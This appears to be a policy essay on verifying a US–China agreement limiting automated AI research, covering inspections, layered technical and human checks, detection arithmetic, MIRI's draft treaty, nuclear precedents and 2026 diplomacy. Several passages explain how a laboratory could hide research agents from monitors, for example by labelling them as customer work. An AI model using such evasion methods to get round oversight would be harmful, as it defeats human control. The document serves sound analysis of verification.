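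The interviews could also endanger innocent people. A government may suspect anyone who spends half an hour alone with a rival's officials, especially someone with family or former colleagues in that country. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department's China Initiative investigated many scientists for links to China. Several prosecutions collapsed, and critics said the programme had cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese descent. Random selection gives some protection, because employees do not choose to meet the inspectors and many of their colleagues meet them too.

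That protection disappears if inspectors use the meetings to recruit agents. In 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UN inspection teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government's communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the Security Council replaced their organisation that December. A treaty could bar intelligence officers from the interview teams and let both states vet the interviewers. The verifying state's spies would still look for sources elsewhere, but if they approached anyone on the interview list, the other government would have a reason to stop sending its staff to interviews.

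## Judging whether the evidence could support a treaty

How much a gap in the evidence matters depends on what a state has promised. Some arms control treaties have no checks. AMC Insights examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulated had no oversight. Two states racing to automate AI research would probably want more than each other's word, because each could gain a lot by cheating.

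### Four obligations, from notification to a ban

The mildest obligation would be to notify the rival of milestones, such as when agents lead half of a laboratory's research tasks. Both states would need the same definition of "lead" and a law requiring companies to report the share of tasks that agents lead. Anthropic's index shows that a company can produce such a figure, though no current law requires it. Test scores and insiders might indicate that a state had failed to report a milestone, but they would rarely prove it. A state that expects to win outright has little reason to announce how close it is, and Daley thinks this kind of reciprocal warning is most plausible when neither side expects a temporary advantage to last.

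Inspectors could verify only part of a declaration of how each state uses its computing power. They can already count chips and meter electricity, and experimental detectors can usually distinguish training from inference if nobody disguises the work. Separating customers' requests from those of research agents requires equipment that engineers are only beginning to test. The two states could therefore start by declaring only how many chips are used for training, used for inference or idle, and divide inference into customer and research use once the equipment works.

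A cap on internal research agents depends on that division. Inspectors would need network taps, complete logs, and a way to judge the purpose of sampled requests. They would also need to find fairly small hidden sites.

A ban on fully automated research would be the hardest obligation to verify. A laboratory could keep a few managers who approve whatever the agents propose, and claim that people are still in charge. Logs and interviews could show how much thought went into the approvals, but the two states would have to agree on how much thought is enough.

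The time available to find a breach depends on how fast the cheating laboratory pulls ahead:

time available = tolerable lead / (pace − 1),

where a pace of 1 means the speed at which the other side is advancing. Suppose each state can tolerate a lead of one month. By Tadepalli's equation, moving 10,000 customer chips to research agents in the invented laboratory raises its pace to about 1.46, which gives inspectors about two months. Moving all 40,000 raises the pace to about 2.4 and leaves three weeks. If full automation started a feedback loop and research ran five times as fast, inspectors would have about a week.

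| Obligation | Main checks | What exists in late 2026 | Time to find a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify a rival of milestones | Reporting laws, model tests, insiders | Voluntary company figures and public tests | One month if the pace has doubled |
| Declare computing power by use | Chip counts, searches for hidden sites, meters, signed reports | Counting and metering; detectors tested on a few chips | Two months if 10,000 chips have moved |
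| Cap internal research agents | All of these, plus taps, re-computation and complete logs | Pilots on a few racks | Three weeks to two months |
| Ban fully automated research | All of these, plus records of decisions and interviews | Companies' own records; no agreed test of human control | About one week |

Inspectors have the least time to catch breaches of the most demanding obligations, yet some of the evidence they need is among the slowest to collect. Quarterly interviews and a monthly sample of the logs would be too slow to enforce a ban if a laboratory could gain an advantage by breaking it for just a week. The states could instead set a limit well short of full automation, so that they would still have time to respond to a breach.

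### Six layers

Baker and colleagues offer the most detailed general design for combining checks. They divide verification into four questions: whether the declared models and outputs came from the declared work; whether the models, data and code have the properties the state claims; whether the records cover everything that known data centres did; and whether anyone is hiding chips elsewhere. They then describe six layers of evidence and argue that any one of them, if fully developed, could be enough to answer all four questions.

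Applied to the invented laboratory, the layers would provide different evidence about 10,000 customer chips that secretly run research agents.

| Layer | What it could show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which model and software ran | The agents may use the same model as customers |
| Network taps | The text of a sample of requests | Research may resemble customers' work |
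| Power meters and other physical sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | The activity adds up if the work has a false label |
| Whistleblower programmes | That someone ordered the change | Few people may know |
| Staff interviews | Who directs the research | Few people may know, and they may lie |
| National intelligence | An intercepted message or a source's account | Collection may miss a small group |

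Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which is reasonable for many of the rules they have in mind. Taps and power meters, for example, can fail for different reasons when verifiers are checking which model a laboratory trained. But the layers are less independent when verifiers need to know who the work was for. All three technical layers could miss a laboratory's own research if it looked like a customer's, and all three human layers could fail if only a handful of loyal people knew the secret.

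The design is also limited to the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it would apply to the 10,000 agent chips but not to a 200-chip experiment that lasts a day. Baker and colleagues expect states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

### What several weak checks add up to

Three layers that each catch half of all breaches would together catch

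1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5%

if they fail independently. If the same method of cheating defeats all three, and half of breaches use it, they catch only 50% together. The second and third layers then add nothing.

Real layers probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a fifth of breaches are invisible to every layer. To catch half of all breaches, each layer must then catch 62.5% of the visible ones, so three layers together catch 0.8 × (1 − 0.375^3), or about 76%. Six such layers catch just under 80%, compared with 98% if they were independent, and adding more can't raise the total above 80%. A government with money for one more check should therefore spend it on the breaches that all the existing layers miss, even if the new check catches few others.

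Extra layers also produce extra false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly signalling a breach in a given year, three independent layers give an honest state a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, and six give it a 26% chance. The verifying state could wait for two layers to signal a breach before treating it as one. With three independent layers, this would cut false alarms to about 0.7% but also reduce detection from 87.5% to 50%. With six, detection would be 89% and false alarms about 3%. This is a good argument for building all six, but a weaker one if the layers share a blind spot.

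### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would make some of these judgements unnecessary by prohibiting more. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Companies could keep selling existing models. The treaty's stated aim is to halt AI progress before AI can automate AI research, and ultimately to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task.

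At the speed assumed for the invented laboratory's chips, the 16 H100s that the treaty would allow outside monitored sites would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24, so a small unmonitored group of chips poses little danger by itself. The laboratory's 25,000 training chips would pass 10^24 operations in about 28 hours. Monthly declarations would be too infrequent to stop a breach that takes a day, which may be why the draft gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant monitoring is ready.

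Under the treaty, research agents could still run existing models and test ideas in training runs too small to require approval. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors enforcing this ban would again have to judge the purpose of the work. Their task would be easier in one respect, because any frontier research by agents would be suspicious and they would not have to check whether it exceeded a quota.

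Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, giving up the American lead and risking leaks of secrets through inspection. They say the political will for it does not exist, and they propose building up to it in stages. Their proposal is best understood more narrowly, as a description of what two frightened governments could do if they decided that automated research was too dangerous to continue.

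### Three inspections or seven

Even governments that want a treaty may disagree about how much checking is enough. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy.

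Neither government based its figure, three inspections or seven, on seismology. Suppose there were 100 tremors a year that the instruments could not rule out as nuclear tests, and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have had a 3% chance of visiting the test site with three inspections and a 7% chance with seven. Better intelligence could have improved those odds, but each government still had to decide how much doubt it could accept. They also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

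Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain why better instruments do not end such disputes. Experts can measure how often a detector fails, but politicians decide whether that rate is "adequate". In the test-ban debate, one real problem was that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. Opponents of a ban assumed that the Soviet Union could easily hide tests this way, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what other evidence might reveal the test. A debate over research agents could go the same way. One senator might accept an 80% chance of noticing within two months that 10,000 chips had moved. Another might demand a 99% chance for 1,000 chips, knowing that no inspector could provide it.

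Greater access could reduce the doubt, but it could also reveal weaknesses for a rival to exploit in a later crisis. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley also summarises, argue that this is why arms control is rare. The problem is worst where permitted and prohibited activities share a building. A missile silo is easy to recognise from above and has one purpose, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre's size and power supply are visible, like a silo, but its chips, like a fermenter, may have several uses, serving customers, research and the armed forces.

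Daley argues that espionage fears and political doubts feed each other. Suppose the inspected state reports its chip use every day. Analysts on the other side work out when its laboratories run their biggest experiments, so the inspected state insists on reporting monthly totals instead. Monthly totals leave more room for cheating, and treaty opponents in the verifying state's legislature use this to demand inspections inside the laboratories. The inspected state sees the demand as an attempt to spy and restricts its reports further. Better AI can speed up this cycle and make agreement harder to reach, because a program that is good at spotting violations is also good at extracting secrets from the same data.

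This argument persuasively explains how negotiations can fail, but it does not show that they must, since the United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted inspectors at each other's missile factories. Daley also assumes in his example that both sides see some benefit in mutual warning, and he concedes that verification cannot create a shared interest.

Some American opponents think there is no shared interest. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank, argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because it plans to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. It compares this to German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct in the Cold War. The claim about China's intentions is speculative, but the worry about unequal enforcement has some basis, since a Chinese researcher who told foreign inspectors about a breach could face prison.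 Still, anyone certain that a rival will cheat would need a treaty under which every breach is caught, and there is no way to guarantee that.

### Can inspectors check without learning too much?

Supporters of verification reply that technology can give inspectors the access they need while exposing less secret information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes combining verification hardware with a data centre that both sides have checked, which would serve the same purpose as the sealed computer in Cankaya's design. Dong, at Tsinghua University, also favours records that outsiders can check without trusting the developer, so the idea has some support in China.

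Such checks could interrupt Daley's cycle at the point where the inspected state starts to withhold data. He accepts this in principle and calls the required property "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can confirm what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. But he notes that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in only six narrow tasks. Nobody has shown that a whole verification regime could protect secrets from a hostile state, which might combine many harmless answers with satellite images and intercepted messages.

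Privacy-preserving checks are most convincing when the claim is a number, such as the total computing power used for research. They are harder to design for a cap on research agents, because revealing what a request is for can leak secrets.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) makes a more cautious case for optimism. It concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI development would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has managed. States would need to develop secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. They should also set up an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly if the political will appears. The study concerned development that relies on thousands of specialised chips, so its conclusion applies better to declarations of computing power than to rules about who directs research.

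States could also reduce exposure by verifying compliance remotely instead of admitting inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes that the United States and Russia cooperate to verify nuclear limits by remote sensing, because Russia has suspended its participation in New START and opposes intrusive inspections. It cites SALT II, a 1979 treaty that relied largely on each side's own satellites and other monitoring systems. A similar arrangement could confirm the number and size of large data centres, but it would do little to verify the three harder obligations, which depend on what the chips inside are doing.

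### Fifty specialists

IFP reports that, by optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. By comparison, the United States kept thirty inspectors at the gates of a single Soviet missile factory. IFP's analysts warn that unless the technology improves, governments will be able to verify only blunt measures, such as shutting down data centres, and that "pacing" could come to mean a pause.

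They want the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry. It would decide which claims need checking and by when, pay engineering teams and coordinate access to hardware. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and a good cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions. Most university groups couldn't afford this, but it is a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier data centre.

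The most useful proposal may be a contest where teams make mock agreements about how to use their own small clusters. Each cluster would draw less than a megawatt, enough for roughly 800 chips. Prizes would go to teams that break an agreement without detection and to teams that prove a breach. The contest would provide evidence, now missing, of how often each layer catches a determined opponent and whether the layers fail together. The organisers would have to keep some methods secret while publishing the success rates.

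A joint experiment between rivals would be even more valuable. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it, partly because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country's scientists used their own instruments to measure an explosion at the other's test site, which gave both sides shared data about what each method could measure. Both governments ratified the treaty in 1990, after negotiating new verification rules. Better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev also helped.

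An AI equivalent could be much smaller. American and Chinese engineers could fit the same taps and meters to one rack in each country, run agreed work on it, and take turns trying to cheat. Neither side would need to expose a real model. Speed would matter more than it did with nuclear tests. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the comprehensive test ban of 1996. He recommends short cycles of testing that could begin unofficially, before governments commit to negotiating positions.

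### From Washington to Shenzhen

Official talks between the United States and China have not reached the stage of testing equipment. Their first dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted an end to export controls on chips.

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* notes that they did not agree to slow AI development, and that neither government's announcement mentioned export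 controls or the copying of American models through distillation.

An incident channel is the closest existing step to the mildest obligation, but reporting an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers is different from reporting one that takes over a laboratory's research. Even incident reports will need new institutions. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to pass on. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI, and that the process will probably be gradual and have several parts instead of a single treaty.

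The dialogue was due to meet in Shenzhen in November, according to The Straits Times. Three days before Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, Washington tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. In the version published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

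The most specific result came after the talks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the leaders agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Inspectors cannot check compliance with an unwritten understanding. These accounts describe no commitment on automated research or verification, and they don't make clear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

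Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Shih and eleven colleagues from China, the United States and elsewhere published their joint paper. It draws lessons from past cooperation and considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. The authors say the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing, with officials and industry involved. The paper is not binding, but unofficial work has preceded official cooperation before. In 1986, two years before the Joint Verification Experiment, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed seismometers near the main Soviet test site.

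### How certain must a threat be?

If talks fail, a government might try to deter its rival instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter a bid for dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage it, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

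How certain a state should be before attacking a rival depends on how much worse it would be to attack an innocent rival than to fail to stop a guilty one. If it would be *k* times as bad, an attack makes sense only when the probability of guilt exceeds *k* / (*k* + 1). For covert interference with a training run, *k* might be 1, so the threshold is 50%. For a missile strike on a nuclear power, *k* could easily be 99, so the threshold is 99%. In the earlier example of the odd power readings, the analysts were about 98% certain after three independent signs, so they would need a fourth before a strike.

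The rival's calculation is different. It has reason to hold back only if

gain from cheating < (*d* − *f*) × cost of punishment,

where *d* is the chance of timely punishment if it cheats and *f* is the chance of punishment if it does not. With *d* at 60% and *f* at 5%, the threat has 55% of its full force. If frequent false alarms raise *f* to 30%, it has only 30%. Better detection therefore strengthens deterrence only if it does not raise false alarms by as much.

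Such threats are especially hard to use against research agents. If research ran at five times the normal pace, the verifying state would have about a week to detect the change, confirm it and act. An attack on the hypothetical laboratory would also cut off its customers and would not erase what the agents had already discovered. Satellites and supply records might provide enough certainty to threaten a huge new data centre, but they could not provide it for a change in who does the research inside an existing one.
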